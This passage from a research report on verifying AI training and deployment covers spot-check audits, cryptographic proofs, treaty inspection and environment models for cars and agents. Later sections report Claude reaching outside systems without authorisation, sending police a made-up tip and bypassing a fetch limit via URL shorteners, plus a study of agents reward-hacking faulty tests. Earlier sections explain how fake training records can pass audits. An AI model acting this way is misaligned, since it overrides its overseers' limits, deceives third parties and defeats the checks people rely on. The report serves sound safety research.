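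The segments must be drawn after the trainer's commitment, because a trainer who knew the draw in advance could train honestly in those segments and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes drawing them with a random number that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public blockchain. It also warns against revealing the draws one pass through the data at a time, because a trainer who has seen the last draw can safely fabricate everything that follows.

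The verifier must also check that each segment ends where the next begins, and that the last one ends in the delivered model. Otherwise a trainer could commit to an honest run and deliver a model from a different one. OVIG, the system that Su and colleagues designed for outsourced training, includes this check, but the SciCheck prototype does not yet.

For the comparison, let w be the weights at the start of a segment, w′ the trainer's weights at the end, and ŵ the auditor's weights at the end. SciCheck computes:

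error = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

This error is the distance between the two results divided by the distance the weights moved. It should be close to 0 for an honest segment, and it is exactly 1 if the trainer skipped the training and resubmitted the starting weights. The auditor accepts the run if the error stays below a chosen tolerance in every segment drawn.

When an auditor repeats a whole run and gets a different result, a third party may have to decide who is right. Suppose the run has 1,024 segments, and the two sides agree on the starting weights but not on the final ones. They compare hashes of the weights at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half, and if not, it began in the first. They then split that half in the same way. Ten comparisons narrow the disagreement down to one segment, which a judge can re-run with little computation. This binary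 search also protects an honest trainer from a false accusation, but it only works if honest parties get exactly the same bits, because nearly equal weights have different hashes.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a share s of the segments is false, and the auditor checks k segments drawn at random. As in the calculation for clean training runs, the chance that all k draws miss the false segments is (1 − s)ᵏ, so:

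chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a tenth of the segments in a run are false, checking 29 randomly drawn segments catches at least one false segment with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same probability. For long runs, the number of checks hardly depends on the length of the run. In short runs, drawing each segment at most once helps a little, but if one segment in a run of 1,000 is false, the auditor still has to check 950 segments to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

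Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula against experiments in which a trainer skipped part of the training and faked the record. With ten checks and a tenth of the steps faked, the formula predicts that at most 35 per cent of runs will pass. In the experiments, 31 to 49 per cent passed, depending on the type of network, and the 49 per cent figure came mostly from unlucky draws. With three-tenths of the steps faked, the predicted maximum is 3 per cent, and 2 to 4 per cent passed, again depending on the type of network.

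Spot checks are likely to catch a provider who skips a tenth of the work to save money, but likely to miss one who changes a few updates to plant a hidden behaviour. If an auditor has a 1 per cent chance of checking each update, a single false update has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection. The provider would have to falsify 299 updates before the chance of being caught reached 95 per cent.

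Su and colleagues make up for rare checks with a financial penalty. The provider pays a deposit and loses it if a check fails. In their model of a million-step fine-tuning run, the provider must deposit about $2,436 if auditors check 1 per cent of the run, but only $493 if they check 5 per cent. The size of the deposit depends on how much the provider could gain by cheating. A client can estimate the saving from skipped work, but can hardly know what a hidden behaviour would be worth to somebody else.

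### Choosing the tolerance

Tightening the tolerance catches more cheating but also rejects more honest runs. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs at ten times the largest error they saw when re-running segments of an honest run. For a small image classifier, rounding varied so much that the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. The check still rejected 3 per cent of honest runs of this classifier. It also accepted a fake run in which the trainer had completed only 35 of the 50 steps in one of the segments checked, where the error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65.

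Researchers later showed that a dishonest trainer could fool early proof-of-learning schemes with a log that passed the check but took less computation to produce than honest training.

More checks don't help against a false record that fits inside the tolerance. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, measured this for chains of language-model calls rather than for training. A fixed threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest repetitions and rejected 104 of 105 answers to different questions. But it also accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the right question, even when the checker repeated the computation five times. Repetition measures the distance more precisely, but these answers were within the threshold. The detection formula has the same limitation, because s counts only false segments that would fail the check.

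### Reproducing the trainer's arithmetic

One way to avoid the problem is to make the results match exactly, so the tolerance can be zero. Donaghy and colleagues did this by making their language model's training reproducible bit for bit. Srivastava and colleagues found a method for trainers and auditors with different GPUs. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes the differences between the chips' results.

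The exceptions are values close to the midpoint between two rounded numbers. For example, if both parties round to whole numbers and the trainer gets 2.4999 while the auditor gets 2.5001, their results round to 2 and 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records "down" and the auditor rounds down too. The trainer records a direction only for values near a midpoint, because copying it elsewhere can introduce errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both round to 2, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 1.

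With this method, every pairing of the three GPU types produced identical weights, both for training an image classifier with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million. The auditor needed at most about 25 corrections per step on average, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones, so it had to store about 20 megabytes of rounding decisions per step for GPT-2 and over 90 for the classifier. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. A dishonest trainer could still choose rounding decisions that favour a particular outcome, though there are so few of them that this probably gives little control over the model. The researchers leave the question open.

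Two of the same researchers later worked on Hawkeye, a method that requires no extra work from the trainer. Badash and colleagues worked out how the matrix-multiplication circuits in NVIDIA's GPUs add and round. For example, they fed in numbers that cancel out completely only if the chip adds them as a group, which reveals the order of the additions. They then wrote a simulator that produces the same bits on an ordinary processor. It matched the GPUs in every test across three chip designs and three number formats, with matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096. The auditor only needs to know which GPU the trainer used. However, a training step also contains other operations, and ordinary processors multiply matrices much more slowly than GPUs, so the method is best suited to checking small parts of a run.

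### Checking without identical hardware

Su and colleagues accept that rounding will differ. To make cheating easier to spot, they compare gradients rather than weights, because later parts of the update can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They re-run a short stretch of training on ten types of GPU to learn how much honest runs differ. They then set separate limits for different percentiles of the differences, so that a small average can't mask a large change in a few gradient entries. For real use they triple these limits.

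The largest test model had 4 billion weights, but in the main experiments only one layer with about 25 million weights was trainable. With fixed settings, even the original limits rejected at most 0.433 per cent of honest steps. Reusing the tripled limits for a different dataset raised the rejection rate to as much as 1.1 per cent. The method caught every segment in which the provider had dropped a tenth of a batch, reused old gradients, computed at lower precision or altered the inputs.

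The team also tested an attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them while trying to change particular predictions. With segments of 2,000 steps, every such attack on the language model succeeded against a limit on the distance between weights, but none succeeded against the gradient limits. Having a committee of five auditors check 5 per cent of the run added 14.3 per cent to the total computation. The method assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's internal state, the running averages that some training methods keep alongside the weights.

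Liu and Sharma do most of the checking on the trainer's own machine. After each update, a program records hashes of the batch and a fingerprint of the weights, computed by multiplying the weights by a fixed matrix. It also re-runs a random 1 per cent of updates. Outsiders can then check the resulting certificate without repeating any training. For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times as much memory. The system almost always detected added, removed or substituted data when the change was large enough to count as effective poisoning in earlier research.

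The weak point is the program that signs the certificate, because it runs on a computer that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguised its code to make forgery difficult, and they state that this is an engineering assumption. Their formal security proof assumes a cryptographic version, which they replaced for speed.

SciCheck also tests whether gradient statistics resemble those of honest training. This can expose strong tampering that affects every step, but fake runs that reused genuine statistics passed every statistical detector the team tried and were caught only by re-running. The ten spot checks took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the auditor first had to train a full reference model, so the whole audit took more computation than simply retraining.

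| Method | Largest model tested | How it deals with rounding | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | The trainer records rounding decisions | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus a full repeat by the auditor |
| Badash and colleagues | Single matrix multiplications | A simulator reproduces the GPU's arithmetic | No extra work for the trainer |
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion weights, most of them frozen | Limits on gradient differences | 14.3% more computation when auditors check 5% |
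| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Re-runs take place on the trainer's machine | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 weights | A tolerance on weight differences | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining |

### Cryptographic proofs of training

All these methods require somebody to re-run part of the training, and usually to see the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both by letting a verifier check that a computation followed the stated rules without revealing the private numbers in it.

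Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a trainer claims that C is the product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, A and B. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ, and the check needs less than a thousandth as many multiplications as computing the product in full. Real proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind and also hide the matrices. Because the comparison has to be exact, these systems convert the network's numbers into whole numbers and calculate with remainders after division by a large prime.

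Proofs of training are quick to verify but very slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A 1,000-step run that takes a few minutes would therefore need 34 to 69 hours of proving. These steps train only a small add-on and leave the original weights fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and less than 0.2 seconds to verify the final proof, but Xia and colleagues list the size of that model as not reported. Training that updates all the weights is harder to prove. In a comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, the system from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) needed 22 minutes for one step of an image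 classifier with 10 million weights, while their own method took 6 seconds on a similar task.

Generating the proof is slow partly because AI chips work fastest with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while some proof systems need about 256 bits per number. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that, for one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on one GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

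Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that existing protocols prove the entire process, from the training data and the random seed to the final model. It takes less computation to prove only that the finished model reaches a claimed loss on inputs that an auditor chooses. Xia and colleagues list a system that does this in about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however many steps the training took. Such a proof gives some evidence of the model's quality, but much less of how the trainer produced it.

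Converting to whole numbers also means that these systems prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) sets out a plan for proving the GPU's actual rounded arithmetic. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results during training. An auditor would later pick random entries in a matrix product, and the trainer would prove them correct. By the detection formula, 4,605 checks have only about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of the entries, but a 63 per cent chance of missing one that affects one entry in 10,000.

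They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly because the GPUs would have to run deterministically. Producing the proofs would cost extra, though they expect this to be a fraction of a per cent of the training budget. Nobody has built the system yet, and they expect a working version to take about 36 months. They list 13 open problems, the riskiest of which is proving the backward pass, where training computes its gradients, at a useful scale. Many leading models use both reinforcement learning and a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of a model's weights for each piece of text, and the plan covers neither.

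### Trusted hardware

Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs a program and signs a statement identifying it. Using one is much faster than producing a cryptographic proof, although it slows training somewhat. The client has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences against tampering. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all their guarantees if an attacker extracts the secret signing key from even one GPU.

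A company that rents servers from a familiar supplier may reasonably accept this risk, but rival governments are less likely to. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that states would trust commercial manufacturers to resist foreign intelligence services, or even their own governments. New chips designed for verification might help, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that developing and deploying them would take six to ten years.

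### Re-execution in international agreements

Suppose several countries agree that nobody will train a model above a certain size without safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into checking that each country used its large computing clusters as it declared and checking that it had no large undeclared uses. Re-execution helps only with the declared part. If a data centre could have done 100 units of work and inspectors confirm the 60 that its owner declared, the other 40 might be idle time or a secret training run.

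Inspectors would therefore need several things besides re-execution:

- Computers for the re-runs that both sides trust, in a place that both can guard.
- Power meters and other sensors that estimate how much work a data centre really did, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared total.
- Devices that record the traffic between chips, as evidence of what ran on them.
- Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which can also reveal data centres that nobody declared.

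Cankaya describes how several of these could work together. Recording devices on the network cables hash all the traffic between servers. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, while the data stay in the building. Later it picks random samples, and the owner feeds the corresponding data into isolated computers. These repeat the work and release only an answer in an agreed format. Guards and inspectors make sure nobody rewires the devices. Random sampling can be enough because a country cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time.

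False alarms would be a serious problem. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and inspectors could not tell which from the hash alone. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of workloads a day. If each check had the 0.433 per cent false-alarm rate that Su and colleagues measured in their least favourable test with fixed settings, a million checks would produce about 4,330 false alarms. A company can repeat a failed check, but governments might treat it as a treaty violation. Governments would therefore need much more exact comparisons and an agreed procedure for investigating any remaining mismatches.

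*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a check for computers that only answer users' requests, which doesn't require re-running their work. Answering requests can be done in separate compartments but training a frontier model can't, so inspectors could rule out a large training run by checking that the compartments are separate, without learning what the computers were doing.

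Opinions differ on how soon any of this could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that many agreements could be verified without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to four years for AI systems that could inspect confidential data and report only a harmless result. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but countries could probably get around the technical measures until research makes substantial progress.

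### Faithful training and unsafe models

A model trained exactly as declared can still behave badly. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors could confirm that a developer stayed below an agreed number of training operations, somebody would still have to show that the limit makes models safer.

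## Stating what an open environment may contain

A model's behavior also depends on the inputs it receives in use. An engineer verifying a network on its own only has to state which inputs to consider. Once the network controls a car, each output affects later inputs, because braking now changes the distance to the car ahead a moment later. A proof about the car therefore needs a description of the road as well as the network.

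*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the general form of a verification problem. A verifier takes a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a property, Φ, and determines whether S has property Φ in E. In the vancomycin proof, S was the dosing network, E the equations for the patient's body and Φ the safe limit. If a patient's body doesn't follow those equations, the drug may do harm even though the theorem is correct.

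### Broad and narrow environment models

A device driver's environment is fairly easy to model. The driver interacts with the rest of the computer through a well-defined interface, and engineers can let the modelled environment do anything that a few constraints allow. Such a model deliberately includes more behaviour than the real environment can produce, so a property that holds in the model also holds in reality.

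Seshia and colleagues explain why this fails for a car in rush-hour traffic. If the other drivers may do anything, the verifier will find a crash in almost every situation, and most of these crashes will involve driving that nobody would ever see. So many false alarms make the verifier useless in practice. A narrower model removes the false alarms by excluding some behaviour, but some of the excluded behaviour may really happen. A more basic problem is that engineers may be unable to list the variables that matter. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, describes such open environments as having no clear boundaries. These environments change over time, sometimes abruptly, and may contain adversaries.

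A benchmark in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a verification result can depend on what the environment is allowed to do. A set of networks advises a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For most kinds of advice, the pilot may respond with any of three accelerations. The specification covers every possible choice, but some tools can't handle that efficiently, so the organisers allow two simpler models of the pilot. One pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and the other always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. With the same networks and an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the first pilot stays safe and found a violation for the second.

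Even the second model doesn't cover every pilot. The networks give new advice each second based on the aircraft's position, so a pilot who starts with a less dangerous acceleration might receive worse advice later.

Seshia and colleagues suggest working backwards from the property to be proved to find assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the proof and that the system can check while it runs. Ideally these are the weakest sufficient assumptions, although a stronger one may be easier to check. For example, a car can measure whether the vehicle ahead is braking harder than the proof allows, but not whether its driver is about to. By 2017, they had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

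### Verifying a cruise control

In a simple benchmark from the same competition, a network controls the speed of a car that follows another car. The network has five layers of 20 units each, and receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed between the two cars. Every 0.1 seconds it outputs a command to accelerate or brake.

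The environment model consists mainly of equations of motion. Each car's position changes with its speed, and its speed changes with its acceleration. The acceleration follows the command with a short delay:

rate of change of acceleration = −2 × acceleration + 2 × command − 0.0001 × speed²

The last term stands for air resistance. The cars start within these ranges, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second:

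| | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

The lead car then receives a constant braking command of −2. For the next five seconds, the following car has to obey this rule:

distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed

At 30 metres per second, the required distance is 52 metres. The cars start between 79 and 100 metres apart.

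This is called closed-loop verification, because the network's outputs feed back into its inputs. The verifier starts with the range of possible starting states. It bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in that range, then encloses all the positions and speeds the cars could reach in the next 0.1 seconds. These become the starting range for the next round, and after 50 rounds the verifier has covered five seconds. The ranges can grow from round to round, as the ranges of weights did during training, if the verifier doesn't account for how the quantities depend on one another. CROWN-Reach therefore bounds the commands with linear functions of the cars' state, and combines these with polynomial bounds on the motion.

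All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the property. CORA took 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and JuliaReach 0.5. The fourth, immrax, took 0.12 seconds, but it modeled the network as updating its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, so its proof applies to a slightly different car. In another benchmark, where a network balances a pendulum, the other three tools proved that the pendulum meets its specification, while immrax, again using continuous control, found a violation.

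The cruise-control proof is also weaker than it sounds, because a network that never reacted to the lead car's braking would have passed too. If the following car ignored the lead car and held its speed, the distance after five seconds would still be about 67 metres in the worst starting position, well above the required 52. The car would break the rule only after about 6.6 seconds. The proof does rule out a network that speeds up dangerously.

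The environment model leaves out most of what makes driving difficult:

- Sensor errors. The network receives exact distances and speeds, whereas a real car has to estimate them from cameras, radar or other sensors.
- Other road users. Nobody cuts in from another lane or steps onto the road.
- Hard braking. An emergency stop can reach about −8 metres per second squared. A car that held its speed would then break the rule after about 3.3 seconds.
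- The road and the car. There are no hills, ice or worn brakes.
- Closer starts and longer times. Nothing follows for cars that begin 60 metres apart, or for the sixth second.

Researchers could add some of these, but each one enlarges the ranges the verifier must follow. The benchmarks are already hard to verify, though none of their networks has more than a thousand units or more than 12 inputs. To verify a small drone's altitude control, CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds, while JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA had to shrink each of four starting ranges to 40 per cent of its width, leaving less than 3 per cent of the original region. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking benchmark, which has an unusually complicated safety rule.

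### When the input is a camera image

Verifying a network that steers by camera requires an environment model that predicts what the camera will see. Nobody can write equations for how a road looks from every position and in every light. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), Katz, Corso and colleagues used a second network to predict the camera's view instead.

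Their example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera. They trained an image generator on pictures from a flight simulator. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and a few numbers that account for other variation between pictures, and produces a plausible camera image. They then joined the generator to the steering network, so that the combined network maps the aircraft's position directly to a steering command. A verifier therefore has to split a handful of input ranges instead of one for every pixel. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre line. The image-generator tasks in the 2025 verification competition use the same idea, which is why such large networks had so few varying inputs.

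The proof covers every image that the generator can produce from the allowed numbers. It covers the images that a real camera will record only if the generator can produce those too. If the training pictures contained no puddles, the generator has probably never learned to produce one, and the verifier won't check any images with puddles. A less obvious error is for the generator to produce a realistic runway that doesn't match the position it was given. Every image then looks right, but the proof is based on the wrong relation between the camera image and the aircraft's position.

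Katz and colleagues provide a useful measure of how well the generator reproduces plausible images. But the measure is a statistical test on a sample of images, so the whole guarantee is only as strong as that test. The sample also came from a simulator, and an engineer would still have to show that the simulator's images resemble those of a real runway.

### Restricting where the system works

If engineers can't describe everything a system may meet, they can limit where and when it operates. Car makers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. A driverless taxi service might operate only in certain districts, on mapped streets, and never in heavy snow. The vancomycin network also has a domain, because its proof covers patients aged 18 to 89.

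A restricted domain makes the environment model smaller and easier to justify. Topcu and colleagues stress that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so whoever makes one should state explicitly what it does and doesn't guarantee. The restriction also limits what the system can do, because a taxi that never leaves the mapped district can't take passengers to the airport outside it. And the restriction works only if the system can detect when it is about to leave its domain. A map makes this easy for a district boundary, but a condition such as "no heavy rain" requires a reliable way to measure rain.

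The domain also describes only the conditions that somebody thought of. A list of streets and weather doesn't exclude a burst water main, a parade or a bystander directing traffic. Restricting the domain makes such events rarer, but the environment remains open.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer can also add a detector that compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input looks too different. The car may then slow down or hand control to a person. Usually, the detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and the developer sets the alarm threshold using a collection of ordinary inputs.

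Developers can estimate from ordinary inputs how often the detector will raise false alarms. If 1 per cent of these inputs exceed the threshold, a camera that delivers ten images a second will cause about 360 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to cut the rate to 0.01 per cent leaves about four an hour, but the detector will also miss more of the inputs that should raise an alarm. How many it misses depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like, which nobody knows in advance.

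The scores themselves can be misleading, even when they come from a model trained to estimate the probability of each image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on, so a test that treated improbable images as unfamiliar would have missed the house numbers.

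An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous. A purple car is unusual but needs no special treatment, while a stopped school bus may look ordinary and still require a specific response.

### What old data can guarantee about new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. Without some assumption that links the two, test results guarantee nothing about performance on the new data. Suppose a set of test photographs contains no snow. Two models give the same answers on every photograph without snow, but one is always right on photographs with snow and the other is always wrong. Their test scores would be identical, even with more snowless photographs in the test, so the scores can't be used to tell the models apart.

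To get a guarantee, a developer has to assume a limit on the change. Let F be the set of inputs on which the model fails. Let P(F) be the probability of meeting such an input in the test conditions, and Q(F) the probability in the new conditions. The right answer to each input is assumed to stay the same. Two simple limits are:

- If no set of inputs becomes more probable by more than t, then Q(F) ≤ P(F) + t.
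- If no set of inputs becomes more than B times as probable, then Q(F) ≤ B × P(F).

Both follow from applying the assumption to the set F. If a model has a failure rate of 0.1 per cent in testing and t is 5 percentage points, its failure rate in use could be as high as 5.1 per cent, because all of the inputs that become more common might be ones on which it fails. If B is 10, the limit is 1 per cent. The second assumption gives a lower limit here, but it doesn't allow for inputs that had no chance of appearing in the test, because a probability of zero multiplied by 10 is still zero.

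Ben-David and colleagues found a more refined bound in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It has this form:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + difference between the inputs + λ

The middle term measures only the differences between old and new inputs that the available models could detect. A developer can estimate it without knowing the right answers, by training a model to tell old inputs from new ones. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single available model could achieve across both kinds of data. It is large when the same input calls for different answers in the two settings, as when a hand signal means "go" in one country and "stop" in another. Measuring λ requires right answers for the new data, and a developer with enough of them could test the model directly.

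A proof that a property holds for every input in a region remains valid when the frequency of those inputs changes, even if dangerous ones become common. It stops applying when inputs leave the region or when the environment no longer behaves as modeled, for instance because the brakes have worn down. Proofs and statistics therefore rest on different assumptions about the future, and an assessor has to check the ones that the evidence depends on.

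### Evidence from driverless cars

The remaining option is to gather evidence in the real environment. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving this would take for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, the formula for clean runs requires about 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

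These figures made road testing look hopeless for demonstrating safety before release. Fleets have since grown much faster than the example assumed. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. At the two million miles a week it reported that year, its cars would cover 275 million miles in less than three years.

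Serious injuries are also a useful measure, and because they are more common than deaths, a difference shows up sooner. In Waymo's comparison for those 127 million miles, its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer on average in those places. Extending it to a city with icy winters requires one of the assumptions from the theory above.

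An assessor also has to decide what counts as a failure. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another of them. Counting every death in a crash that involves a driverless car would end the failure-free record and raise the distance needed from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Counting only crashes that the driverless car caused seems fairer, but it makes the result depend on judgements about blame.

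A low average can also hide particular weaknesses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally driven past stopped school buses. Any competent list of American driving situations would include school buses. The environment model may have covered them fully, but the cars still behaved wrongly.

A power cut in San Francisco the same month was closer to a real surprise. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and according to the company they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm what they saw. With lights out across much of the city, so many requests arrived together that answers came late, and cars blocked streets while they waited. An environment model with one car and one junction could not have revealed this problem, because the delays came from many cars sending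 requests at once.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported that the car had braked from 17 to below 6 miles per hour before the impact and that the injuries were minor. Under a broad model, in which a child may emerge from behind any parked vehicle at any moment, a car that must never hit anyone can only crawl along most city streets. A safety proof based on a narrower model that excludes such children would not cover this accident.

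### Agents on the open internet

AI agents face a more open environment than cars do, because they can act on almost any computer connected to the internet. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported examples of both problems Russell and colleagues had described: a false assumption about the environment and a wrong requirement.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. The test's designers relied on this one explicit assumption to keep the exercise harmless, but a configuration error had left Claude connected to the open internet.

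The episode also shows how hard it can be to gather evidence about a system in use. The company first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three of the cases. It had missed a set of records of tests with internet access, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was not found until August. The company then searched about 481 million records, of which Claude itself reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as severe.

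The second report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), concerns less serious behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts the best-known case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police a made-up tip. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage of the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), so a model could have followed every listed rule and still sent the tip.

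In another group of cases, Claude got around a limit on its tool for fetching web pages by using URL shorteners, which are public services that give a long web address a short alias. An engineer could have written a model of the tool and proved that the limit was effective, but the proof would have failed in practice unless the model included URL shorteners. A detector for unusual inputs would probably not have flagged them, because they are a familiar and harmless part of the internet.

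Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, which restricted the operating domain. That is sensible for a test, but customers often want an agent because it can use the web.

### Agents as one another's environment

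When several agents work together, each one's output becomes part of the others' environment. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how this affects models whose weights stay fixed. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

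When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each member's earlier code and whether it had passed the tests. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. A developer who tested this model only on its own would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

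Small details of the environment had large effects. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members given an empty file without the sentence. An engineer would be unlikely to list that sentence as a safety-relevant feature of the environment before seeing the result.

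Rejecting the cheats offered only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment with a single cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Failures that spread also violate the independence assumption behind the formula for clean runs. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, so one bad output made others more likely. If agents in a team of 16 start out cheating independently at 7 per cent, the rate for an agent working alone, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 69 per cent. If the tests accept that cheat,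 the 7 per cent rate no longer describes how often agents in the team cheat.

The effect is not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, which puts its cheating rate in that setting below 3.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second of two problems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. It is not known how often such chains begin in ordinary use. Even so, the effect shows that a property of one agent doesn't automatically extend to a group of identical agents.

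### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that proofs about a system and its environment could protect people from very powerful AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts, which correspond closely to E, Φ and the verifier of Seshia and colleagues:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
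- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of serious harm. Tegmark and Omohundro argued for a stronger guarantee in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

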